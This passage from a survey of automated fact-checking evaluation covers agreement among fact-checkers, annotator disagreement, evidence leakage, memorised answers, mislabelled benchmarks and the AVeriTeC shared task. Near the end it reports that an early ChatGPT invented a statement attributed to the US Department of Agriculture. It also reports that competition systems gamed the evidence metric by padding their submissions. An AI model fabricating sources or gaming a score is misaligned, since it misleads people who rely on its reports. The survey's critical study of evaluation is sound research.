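Measured agreement also depends on how claims are matched. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and others that looked at three broad subjects. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Two statements about the debt can deserve different verdicts, so comparing verdicts by subject may reveal conflicts that comparing verdicts on identical claims would not.

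### The dispute over ambiguous statements

Some critics think there is a more basic problem than the rating scales. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

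An opinion piece from AEI, an American think tank, makes a similar complaint about a more recent case. PolitiFact rated Trump's statement "I've stopped six wars" Mostly False. The piece argues that nobody can know what would have happened without him, so the rating is only a difference of opinion. The statement makes at least three claims: that there were six wars, that they have stopped, and that Trump stopped them. Records could largely settle the first two, while the third is about cause and effect. Readers cannot tell from a single rating which claim failed.

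Amazeen defended fact-checking in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argued that Uscinski and Butler had repeated the selection problem they accused fact-checkers of, because some of their examples came from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Uscinski replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that Amazeen could not infer accuracy from agreement among fact-checkers, because shared political bias would produce agreement just as well as shared access to the truth. He also accused her of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or contested causes.

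Uscinski is right that agreement does not prove accuracy. Fact-checkers also read each other, as PolitiFact's use of the Snopes article on DMX shows, so two matching verdicts may not be independent. Markowitz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by checking ten of the shared statements themselves without consulting any published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on eight statements and three agreed on the other two, and the team concluded that these results confirmed the published verdicts. Ten statements are too few to rule out a common bias. The researchers also looked at Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, but PolitiFact had only 11 suitable statements from that period.

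Still, shared bias does not explain the pattern of agreement very well. Bias should matter most where the evidence leaves the most room for judgement, so outlets that share a political bias should also agree about half-truths. In fact, they agree least about these. This fits the simpler explanation that the outlets find the same facts and then weigh them differently.

Uscinski and Butler's criticism therefore applies best to mixed statements, causal claims and predictions. Vlachos and Riedel left claims about causes and the future out of their 2014 dataset. Editors don't claim that their ratings are very precise. Holan compared them to critics' ratings of films and restaurants, which lead readers to a longer review. That defence works when the rating accompanies an article, but not when a classifier outputs only the rating.

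### Disagreement about which claims to check

Fact-checkers choose the same claims far less often than they reach the same verdicts. The 749 matches made up 6.4% of Snopes's claims. Correcting for both kinds of matching error would raise this to about 7%, if the error rates from Lim's data apply. The company Logically, which combines human checkers with AI, shared 9.6% of its American claims with PolitiFact and 6.2% with Snopes.

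Overlap was much higher when the Post tried to record all of Trump's false and misleading statements. Its database included 77.4% of those that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. Some of the rest may be missing because the database left out statements with a single Pinocchio, rather than because the two outlets selected different statements to check. PolitiFact's half-truths were missing most often, at 35% compared with about 20% for each harsher rating.

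The organisations also use different rules to choose claims. PolitiFact looks for statements that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and that would make a typical person wonder whether they are true. Snopes mainly follows its readers' interest, and FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true. About 29% of the claims Snopes published were True or Mostly True, compared with 11% at PolitiFact. Choosing claims takes practice even with written criteria, as Haas found while working at PolitiFact during the 2018 midterm campaign (*RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*).

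None of these comparisons shows how often editors would disagree if they chose from the same list. An organisation may skip an important claim because it has no time, the subject is outside its remit or someone else has already dealt with it. Anyone who trains a claim detector on one outlet's archive and treats everything the outlet did not check as unworthy of checking would therefore penalise the detector for flagging claims that another outlet did check.

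*ViClaim* (2025), a dataset for detecting claims in videos, comes closer to a direct test because several annotators judged the same material. They disagreed often, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the task rather than to careless work. The dataset therefore includes soft labels, which are fractions between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The researchers weight each annotator by how far they trust that person's answers, then calculate each soft label by adding the weights of the annotators who answered yes. If three annotators have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last answer yes, the soft label is 0.7. The researchers had also contacted annotators whose answers differed from a gold standard, which may have removed some honest disagreement before they calculated the labels.

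### Keeping disagreement in verdict datasets

Annotators also disagree when they only have to judge whether a given text supports a claim. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, introduced the first version of a dataset now called AmbiFC. They took yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, had crowdworkers rewrite them as claims, and asked others whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported or refuted the claims. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.361, compared with 0.68 for FEVER, which had used only the introductions of articles. For introductions alone, the new dataset's kappa was 0.522.

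Most of the disagreement was about whether a section was evidence at all. Annotators were split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections and between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, but between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. Some claims also lacked necessary details. About 15% of claims had both supporting and refuting sections. One example is a claim that the legal drinking age is 18, which is true in Britain and false in the United States.

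In 2021 the researchers used a statistical method to resolve these disagreements into single labels and discarded the most uncertain 5% of annotations. This made the dataset tidier but removed the cases where a confident verdict is most likely to be wrong. Glockner and colleagues kept the disagreement in their 2024 version and trained models to predict the distribution of annotators' answers. If three of five annotators choose "supported" and two choose "neutral", the target is 60% "supported" and 40% "neutral". They also found that disagreement was more common with certain kinds of ambiguous language.

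A 60% label doesn't show what the annotators disagreed about. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, therefore asked people to rewrite disputed AmbiFC claims until the evidence clearly supported them. One claim was "The king of Cambodia does have power." According to the evidence, the king had no political power under the constitution, but Norodom Sihanouk's word had carried much influence. The revised claim was that the king "has no political power, but has had influence". Other annotators checked the revisions and could revise them again, up to three times. The researchers collected 1,501 revisions and trained a model on them. In a human evaluation, the model clarified claims 72% of the time.

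Rewriting a claim to fit the evidence would help a reader who wants to know what is true. It would be too generous as a verdict on a politician, because the evidence always supports the revised claim, whatever the politician meant. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues avoid this by leaving the claim unchanged and having the system explain which pieces of evidence conflict.

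Some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes rather than ambiguity. In a screening question, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos gave annotators the claim that Gold is the highest award an album can get. About 15% of the revisions named Platinum, although the same passage went on to describe Multi-Platinum and Diamond. These annotators had apparently stopped reading once they could reject the claim. A dataset that keeps every answer will also include such mistakes.

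Asking annotators how sure they are can help to separate disagreement caused by uncertainty from disagreement caused by error. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether source documents support what a language model has written, found that agreement fell to 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha for claims where at least one annotator reported uncertainty. Researchers could send those claims to more annotators and treat disagreement among confident annotators as a possible sign of error.

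### Three meanings of a verdict

Much of the confusion about agreement arises because one label can answer three different questions. The claim that members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022 gets a different verdict for each:

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | False | Their salaries had not changed since 2009. |
| Does this passage support it: "The 2022 spending bill increased the budgets of lawmakers' offices"? | Not enough information | The passage does not mention salaries. |
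| What would PolitiFact publish? | Mostly False | Its editors took the larger office budgets into account. |

The claim's truth does not depend on who checks it or what they have read, but different passages can support or refute it. A salary table would refute it, for example, while a mistaken news report could support it. Annotators for FEVER and AmbiFC judge whether the evidence supports a claim, so they can agree perfectly on a label even when the source is wrong.

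The verdict an organisation would publish depends on its editorial rules and on the date. Snopes rated the pay claim False. FactCheck.org does not use a rating scale and, according to the American Press Institute, is careful to call statements taken out of context "misleading" rather than false. A researcher who combines the archives of these three organisations and maps their verdicts onto one set of labels mixes three editorial policies. A system tested on those labels will then be marked wrong for some verdicts that another of the three organisations would have given.

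Predicting one organisation's verdicts can still be useful. PolitiFact's editors, for example, might want a program that suggests ratings consistent with their past decisions. But it is a mistake to present such a program as a test of whether claims are true. In *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, Yee makes a related distinction between whether a concept of misinformation is justified and whether a classifier tracks it. In the four projects Yee examined, the labels came from sources as different as paid crowdworkers, volunteers from a climate website and China's state news agency. A score above 90% against labels from any of these sources would show only that a classifier had learned to reproduce that source's judgements.

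Yee proposes involving more of the people affected in deciding what counts as misinformation. This makes sense for judging whether a claim is "misleading", which depends partly on what audiences expect, but it would not help establish whether congressional salaries rose.

A system trained on published verdicts also learns their mistakes. *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (2023) cites the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Western media widely dismissed it as a conspiracy theory for most of 2020, and fact-checkers changed their position in 2021 as calls for an investigation grew. During the controversy, Facebook's automated system labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and the company corrected the label after the publisher complained.

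An ordinary test would not reveal such an error, because researchers usually take the training and test labels from the same archive. If one set contains a premature "false", the other is likely to contain similar errors. A system that repeated the 2020 consensus on the laboratory theory would have scored well on verdicts from that year, while one that answered "not enough information" would have lost points.

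## Audits of the datasets

Datasets can have faults other than premature verdicts. Clues in the claims can reveal the labels, a claim can lack the details needed to check it, and the evidence can include the finished fact-check. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest audit so far. They collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them closely. Of these, 36 consist of claims of one or two sentences and nine of longer texts.

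### Words and dates that give away the label

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset but not in the world. To find shortcuts in the wording, Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on each dataset. It had to predict whether an item was true or false using only the dataset's 40 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the". They then compared its macro-F1 with that of random guesses made in the same proportions as the labels. Common words should be poor predictors of truth, so a score far above that of the guesses suggests a shortcut.

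They found this problem in six claim datasets. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets about American politics, the name Harris occurs 2,584 times, always in tweets labelled false. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to label any statement about her false.

The second test used only dates. The number that Twitter gives each post contains information about the time of posting, so Thibault and colleagues trained the classifier on its first three digits. Twitter15 and Twitter16, two small collections of 1,490 and 818 items, did worst (F1 scores in %):

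| Dataset | Random guesses | 40 frequent words | Three digits of the post's number | GPT-4 reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 48.9 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 66.5 |
| Twitter16 | 43.3 | 66.4 | 95.9 | 55.8 |

This happens when researchers collect true and false items at different times, so that posts about one news event nearly all have the same label. A classifier that reads the text can also exploit this, because the words reveal the event. A classifier that scores 90% on Twitter16 does worse than a program given only three digits.

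A dataset that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts. Only 15 of the 36 claim datasets had dates to test, and 40 words are a small part of a modern classifier's input. A claim-only baseline, which is given the full claim but no evidence, is a stricter test.

The longer texts did worse, with six of the nine datasets failing the word test. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined one of them, the ISOT corpus of about 45,000 news articles, on which many papers report near-perfect scores. Its true articles all come from the news agency Reuters and its false ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only the subject field got a perfect score because true and false articles have different subject labels.

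Verma cleaned the ISOT dataset by removing the subject field, the name Reuters (found in 99.2% of the true articles) and duplicates, which had put 19.4% of the test articles in the training set as well. The simple classifier's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, because it could still recognise the publishers' styles. A small language model scored even higher on ISOT, but its performance fell further than the simple classifier's on unfamiliar topics. On LIAR, a dataset of short statements rated by PolitiFact, the classifiers ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. LIAR's statements are much shorter than news articles, which may explain part of that drop.

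### Claims that nobody could check

Some claims leave out so much that no system could judge them. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't name the senator. To find out how common such claims are, three of the study's authors and five other colleagues rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets.

The raters sorted the claims into three groups. A system could judge some from the text alone, such as a report that Bill Clinton had died of poisoning. Others needed a web search, such as a claim that a law let people go running during Spain's state of alarm. The rest were too vague even for a search. For example, the claim that COVID-19 cases were rising because testing was rising gave no place or date.

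Every rater found at least half of the claims impossible to judge without a search. For systems that can search, the study set a lenient standard, that at least 75% of a dataset's claims should be checkable. Most of the datasets did not meet it, but FEVER did, probably because its annotators wrote short claims that make sense on their own.

Pairs of raters agreed on 76.9% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.52. A majority vote would have been a poor way to settle the disagreements, because a claim that could refer to either of two senators is ambiguous even if only one rater notices. Thibault and colleagues therefore counted the disputed claims first as uncheckable and then as checkable, and averaged the two results. Even with every disputed claim counted as checkable, many datasets had a large share of uncheckable claims.

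The raters saw only the text of each claim. Streeting's sentence about the waiting list would also have been hard to judge without its speaker and date, which Vlachos and Riedel had included in the task in 2014. Some of these claims may therefore be checkable if researchers restore the context that they or their sources left out.

Uncheckable claims also make scores harder to interpret. In a later experiment, GPT-4o with web search tended to score higher on datasets with more checkable claims (a correlation of 0.56). Within a dataset, though, checkability hardly predicted whether a verdict matched its label. A system can get an uncheckable claim right by luck, so a two-point lead over another system may not show that it is better at fact-checking.

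A search tool raised GPT-4's score on only 14 of the 24 datasets on which Thibault and colleagues tested it, although it should help a lot if half of the claims need a search. GPT-4 may have memorized some answers during training, and the scoring may have understated the benefit.

### Valid answers that count as errors

Thibault and colleagues looked at cases where a language model's verdict differed from the reference label. Two of the authors read the model's reasoning and judged whether it was wrong, not wrong or open to interpretation. They did this for LIAR-New, which contains PolitiFact claims from 2021 and 2022, for FEVER, and for MM-COVID, a multilingual dataset about the pandemic:

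| Dataset | Model, with web search | Mismatches read | Reasoning valid | Reasoning invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | GPT-4 | 100 | 55 | 30 |
| FEVER | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 38 | 34 |
| MM-COVID | GPT-4 | 70 | 39 | 3 |

Some of the valid answers were pedantic. For example, the model's objection to the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place" was that Vietnam is a country. In other cases the dataset left out context. PolitiFact had rated one statement false because it came with a fake video, but the dataset's text did not mention the video and was true without it.

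The LIAR-New figure depends heavily on discussion between the two annotators. At first they agreed on only 60 of the 100 answers (a kappa of 0.36), and both considered the reasoning valid in 38. After they discussed their disagreements, the number both considered valid rose to 55. They did not do this for FEVER, so the comparable figure for both datasets is 38. For MM-COVID the paper reports 44% agreement, which cannot be right, because the 42 joint judgements in the table are already 60% of the 70 answers. Perhaps 44 was the number of answers on which they agreed.

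The annotators also read the model's explanations, which may have persuaded them, and their standard was sometimes lenient. For example, in April 2022 PolitiFact checked a statement that inflation had risen in every month of Biden's presidency. The model labeled it false using data up to January 2024, and the study counts this as correct. That answer is reasonable if the statement is read without a date, but it is wrong for the statement as originally made.

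The main finding is still believable. Even before discussing their judgments, two readers accepted more than a third of the answers counted as errors on each dataset. They also read 200 answers that matched the labels and agreed that the reasoning was wrong in only one. Scoring answers against the labels therefore seems to underrate these models more often than it overrates them.

As a possible replacement, Thibault and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score how far a model's explanation contradicted the professional fact-check. The results agreed with the human judgements on LIAR-New 68% of the time. This agreement is weak, because always answering "valid" would have been right for 55 of the 85 mismatches with a clear human judgement, or 65%. The researchers do not recommend this method as a main measure.

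### The proposed quality check

Thibault and colleagues want every paper to explain why its data and scoring can support its conclusions. They call this Evaluation Quality Assurance and suggest that even one paragraph in the methods section would help. They recommend that authors read at least 25 random cases that their system got right and 25 that it got wrong, looking at the input, output and reference label. They also want authors to run statistical tests, such as those for words, dates and checkability, and publish any problems they could not rule out. For example, if a system is meant for many countries but was tested only on American politics, the paper should say so.

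Reading 25 cases is enough to find common faults. A fault that affects 10% of the cases has a 93% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 1% has only a 22% chance. Statistical tests are needed to find a problem like the one in Twitter16, where each post looks normal on its own. Thibault and colleagues did not test whether following their advice leads to better conclusions, but the check takes so little effort that researchers have few good reasons to skip it.

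### Evidence that the fact-check created

Another problem, which the check does not directly cover, is where the evidence comes from. In 2020 a claim spread that "half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". Before anyone had checked it, no document was likely to say that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because people rarely write about things that are not happening. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on a false assumption about squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

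Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, used this example to question how the field had set up its task. They studied 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on things such as images or scam websites. For the other 75, they recorded the main way in which the fact-checkers had refuted the claim:

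| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on experts | 1 |

The systems of the time searched for text related to a claim and checked whether that text contradicted it, which matches only the second row. For 49 of the 75 claims, the fact-checkers had to know where the claimant got the idea. One claim gave illiteracy rates for women in Morocco. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers refuted it by tracing the numbers to a ten-year-old request report from USAID, the American aid agency. A system given only the sentence would not have identified this document as relevant.

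These counts show how fact-checkers worked, but they do not prove that direct counter-evidence was missing in the other 55 cases. An agent that can search repeatedly could also try to trace a claim's origin, which the systems of 2022 did not do. But the study also showed how datasets had obscured the problem. Glockner and colleagues checked whether the evidence in each dataset was sufficient for the verdict and free of information that appeared only after the fact-check. None of the ten datasets with real misinformation met both conditions.

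The researchers looked most closely at MultiFC, a 2019 dataset that combined claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. They searched the evidence for suspicious phrases and web addresses, and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the dataset's 16,244 misinformation claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32 of them. After a small correction for false alarms, the estimated total is about 77%. The leak often came from a different fact-checker, or from a site such as Pinterest that had repeated the verdict.

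Glockner and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the PolitiFact claims in MultiFC. It predicted the right label for 59.3% of the claims with detected leaks but only 25.9% of the others. When they gave it only the search results, without the claims, it did almost as well (59.2% and 23.0%). The model had mostly learned to recognise other people's verdicts, which doesn't help with claims that nobody has checked.

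### Limiting evidence to the past

Later datasets tried to use only evidence from before the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes AVeriTeC, released in 2023, as preventing leakage in this way. AVeriTeC presents the evidence as questions and answers with links to web pages.

Some leaks remained. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes an entry in a competition on the dataset, reports that the evidence included PolitiFact and FactCheck.org articles on the same claims. The system sometimes copied the correct verdict from these articles and still lost points because the annotators had chosen "not enough evidence".

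In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to find out when AVeriTeC's evidence was published. The dataset gives the date when someone archived each page, which may be much later than publication. They found a reliable date for only 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 18.8% of these were newer than the claim. When they restricted a language model to evidence that they could date to before the claim, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.2%. They attribute only about half of this drop to the loss of hindsight and the rest to having less evidence, since the restriction also removed most undated pages. On another dataset, QuanTemp++, little of the evidence was newer than the claims and the restriction made almost no difference.

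Another approach is to filter out fact-checks by their content. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) trained a filter on 91,632 articles to distinguish credible sources, unreliable sources and published fact-checks. This deals with copied verdicts, but ordinary news reports can also reveal how a story ended.

Researchers who let a system search the live web often tell the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose answers were already known. They set the limit at the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. With Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page containing major information from after the limit, and 41% had at least one page that gave the answer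 outright. With DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%.

The later information got in through four routes:

- Sites had updated old pages. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- Old articles had new links beside them. A 2016 article about North Korea appeared next to a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- Pages gave the wrong date. One that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
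- Sometimes an omission gave the answer away. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 did not mention a war, so a reader could infer that there had not been one.

The percentages are approximate because a language model judged the leaks, and it matched human ratings 76.1% of the time. A fact-checking system that reads five pages per claim would also encounter fewer leaks than one that reads 100. But fact-checking studies have relied on the same search engine and date filter.

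Search results can reveal later events even when every page is correctly dated, because the search engine ranks pages by their relevance today. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, favoured content that would have had little prominence before the Hamas attack of 2023. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of the web from the relevant time, but the ranking must also come from that time to avoid this problem.

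### What a model already knows

Using saved pages as evidence does not remove what a model learned during training. The newest claim in AVeriTeC's development set is from October 2020, so today's models may have trained on the published fact-checks of these claims and on many articles that repeated them.

A simple check for memorised answers compares a model's accuracy on claims from before and after the end of its training data. In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-4o fell from 70.07% on older claims to 48.74% on newer ones. But newer claims may be harder or need facts that the model lacks. *Test of Time* (2025) found that such a drop can disappear when a language model rephrases the questions, even though the answers stay the same. A drop is therefore weak evidence of memorised answers, and the lack of one does not show that a test's answers were absent from the training data.

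He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured models' prior knowledge more directly. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had covered in the last three months of 2025 and asked six language models to write a fact-check of each from memory. They compared the evidence in these texts with that in the fact-checkers' articles. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were "potentially contaminated", meaning the model could already supply much of the evidence.

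One of these claims was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The models had learned in training that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. He et al. count this as contamination because they wanted to test searching, and the models could check the claim without it. But this isn't leakage in the usual sense, since a system in real use would also have these facts. A memorized PolitiFact verdict is leakage, because no verdict has been published when a new claim appears.

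All six models did better on contaminated claims, which they could partly check from memory, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1. This may be partly because claims about well-known facts are easier. Gemini 3.0 Flash led on the contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 on the others, but each model had its own list of contaminated claims, so the models were not ranked on the same material. On the 154 claims that were new to all six, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 55.9%. Only 19 of those claims were true, so a few answers could change the order. Stronger models have appeared since.

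Lu and Setiawan tested whether a model had memorised the outcomes of AVeriTeC claims. They gave it the claims without evidence, first as written and then with people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. Its recall for supported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.13, while overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most claims were false and the model now rejected nearly every claim. Lu and Setiawan see the fall in recall as a sign of memory, and an older model that could not have known the outcomes did not show the same drop. However, hiding the names also makes many claims uncheckable. Nobody could say whether an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease, so the fall in recall mixes the effect of memory with the effect of missing information.

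### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All these tests assume that the reference labels are right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. In each item, a system has to decide whether a document supports a statement. An automatic filter had already removed about 42% of the original statements as too unclear to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

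Four language models labelled the items and explained their answers. Where a model disagreed with the reference label, three automatic judges checked its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Two of the study's authors then read each of the 344 remaining items. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all items) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In the other 68, the model was wrong.

The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 items at first, and then reviewed 171 disagreements to find their own mistakes. The line between wrong labels and ambiguous items is therefore uncertain. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. The count of wrong labels is probably too low, because nobody checked the items on which all four models agreed with the label.

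Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking. These are the top five models, with macro-F1 in %:

| Model | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck is a small model built for this task, and the other four are larger general models. Before the corrections, a developer might have concluded that MiniCheck was better than o1.

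The method may exaggerate this reversal. Seo and colleagues looked for errors only where large language models disagreed with the labels, so every correction moved a label towards an answer one of these models had given. They excluded the four models that had found the errors from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may reason in similar ways. Checking a random sample of the other items would have shown how many errors the method missed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers language-model tests in general, made such a comparison and found that 81% of the items its method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

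That audit also found that new benchmarks contain errors copied from old ones, because developers rarely revisit labels after release. Data based on FEVER has a similar problem. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) used such data to test a system that corrects false claims. It found that one of the answers marked as correct was "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona", so the system lost points for giving a better answer.

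Sometimes the definition of a label is at fault. AVeriTeC uses the same label for claims with conflicting evidence and claims that use evidence selectively. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), no model tested reached an F1 of 0.18 on this label. Relabelling individual claims would not fix the problem, because annotators would still have to use one label for two different judgements.

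## Competitions, replications and tests across datasets

A score depends on how researchers judge the evidence and which claims they use, so correct labels alone would not make results comparable. AVeriTeC is useful for studying this because it is the basis of a shared task, a competition in which all teams use the same data and metric. However, its data have leaks and ambiguous labels.

### How AVeriTeC judges evidence

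*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. One annotator took the main claim from each article and added missing context. A second turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third chose a verdict after seeing only the claim, questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the second and third steps, and the researchers dropped any claim whose verdicts still differed.

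A new set of annotators then re-annotated 100 claims. Their agreement with the first set was 0.619 on a version of kappa meant for unevenly distributed labels, and 0.503 on Fleiss' kappa.

FEVER could require a system to find the same Wikipedia sentences as its annotators. On the open web, many pages can establish the same fact, so AVeriTeC compares texts instead. The original metric uses METEOR, which measures how many words two texts share, including synonyms and words with the same stem. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm matches the system's question-and-answer pairs with the annotators' pairs in the way that gives the highest total:

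evidence score = total METEOR score of the best matching / number of annotators' pairs

A system gets 1 for a claim if its evidence score is at least 0.25 and its verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. The AVeriTeC score is the average over all claims.

One claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The annotators wrote four pairs. In one they asked "What was the salary of a newly qualified teacher in the UK in 2018?" and answered £23,720. A competing system asked "What was the starting salary for a newly qualified teacher in 2018?" and answered £22,000. The evidence score works out as follows:

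1. If the question mark counts as a word, the system's pair has 14 words, the annotators' pair has 16, and they share 11. Precision is 11/14, or 0.79, and recall is 11/16, or 0.69.
2. METEOR combines precision (P) and recall (R) as P × R / (0.9P + 0.1R), which gives 0.70. It then deducts about 2% because the shared words are not all in one run, leaving 0.68.
3. The pairs about 2010 differ in the same way, so they also score 0.68. Even if the other two pairs scored nothing, the evidence score would be (0.68 + 0.68) / 4, or 0.34.

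One system passed the evidence test even though the salary in its evidence differed from the annotators' figure by £1,720. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the first competition, lists this example among the highest-scoring evidence. The human rater who compared the two sets of evidence also gave the system full marks for covering the annotators' evidence, so people can miss such contradictions too.

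Good evidence can also get a low score. For a claim that foreign correspondents in China work in an open and free environment, one system's evidence was that nearly half of surveyed correspondents had experienced interference, harassment or violence. The annotators had cited the Communist Party's daily instructions to the media. A human rater gave the system's evidence full marks on every criterion, but it scored low because its wording and length were so different from those of the annotators' evidence.

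The dataset's creators knew about this problem. When they compared the evidence that two sets of annotators had written for the same 100 claims, the average score was 0.22, below the cutoff of 0.25, so many careful human answers would count as failures. Scores also depend heavily on the exact cutoff. Lowering it to 0.20 raised the score of their first baseline system from 0.15 to 0.23.

The evidence is still worth testing, because a system scored only on accuracy gets credit for a correct verdict even when it invents the evidence. The researchers gave the claims to an early version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. It had a higher macro-F1 than the baseline (0.39 against 0.23), but a lower AVeriTeC score (0.10 against 0.15). For a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, it gave the right verdict but supported it with an invented statement that it attributed to the US Department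 of Agriculture.

### The 2024 competition

The 21 teams in 2024 had to check 2,215 claims whose labels were hidden. They could search the web or use a collection of about 955 documents per claim, which the organisers provided. Eighteen teams beat the baseline, mostly with large language models. The table shows the top five teams, the baseline and the team that came last:

| Team | AVeriTeC score | First 1,000 claims | Other 1,215 claims | Human rating of evidence coverage (1 to 5) |
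|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| HUMANE | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| CTU AIC | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Dunamu-ml | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Papelo | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| Baseline | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | not rated |
| Factors | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.3 |

The two groups of claims differ because of an error with dates. For some of the other 1,215 claims, the document collection included pages published after the claim, including finished fact-checks. The organisers doubt that this had a major effect on any group of teams, because a system that used Google instead of the collection also did better on these claims. But CTU AIC gained ten points on them and Dunamu-ml gained none. On the first 1,000 claims alone, CTU AIC would have come fifth instead of third.

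A bigger problem is that the automatic evidence score had almost no correlation with human ratings. Thirteen teams rated samples of one another's evidence, which produced 278 usable ratings. The score's correlation with these ratings was 0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance to the claim. The coverage ratings do not support the organisers' statement that the top teams also did well with the human raters and that the order shifted only slightly. HUMANE, which came second in the competition, was rated below the team that came last. These averages are rough, with about 13 rated examples per team, but they give little reason to trust the automatic score as a measure of evidence.

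Teams could also raise their scores without checking claims any better. The metric did not penalise extra evidence until the tenth pair, so high-scoring systems tended to submit about ten. The baseline's AVeriTeC score rose by half a point when the organisers added two copies of each of its questions. Papelo stopped its system from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", because its language model chose these rare labels too often. The system came fifth, although it got every claim with those labels wrong and could not tell a fact-checker when evidence was missing.

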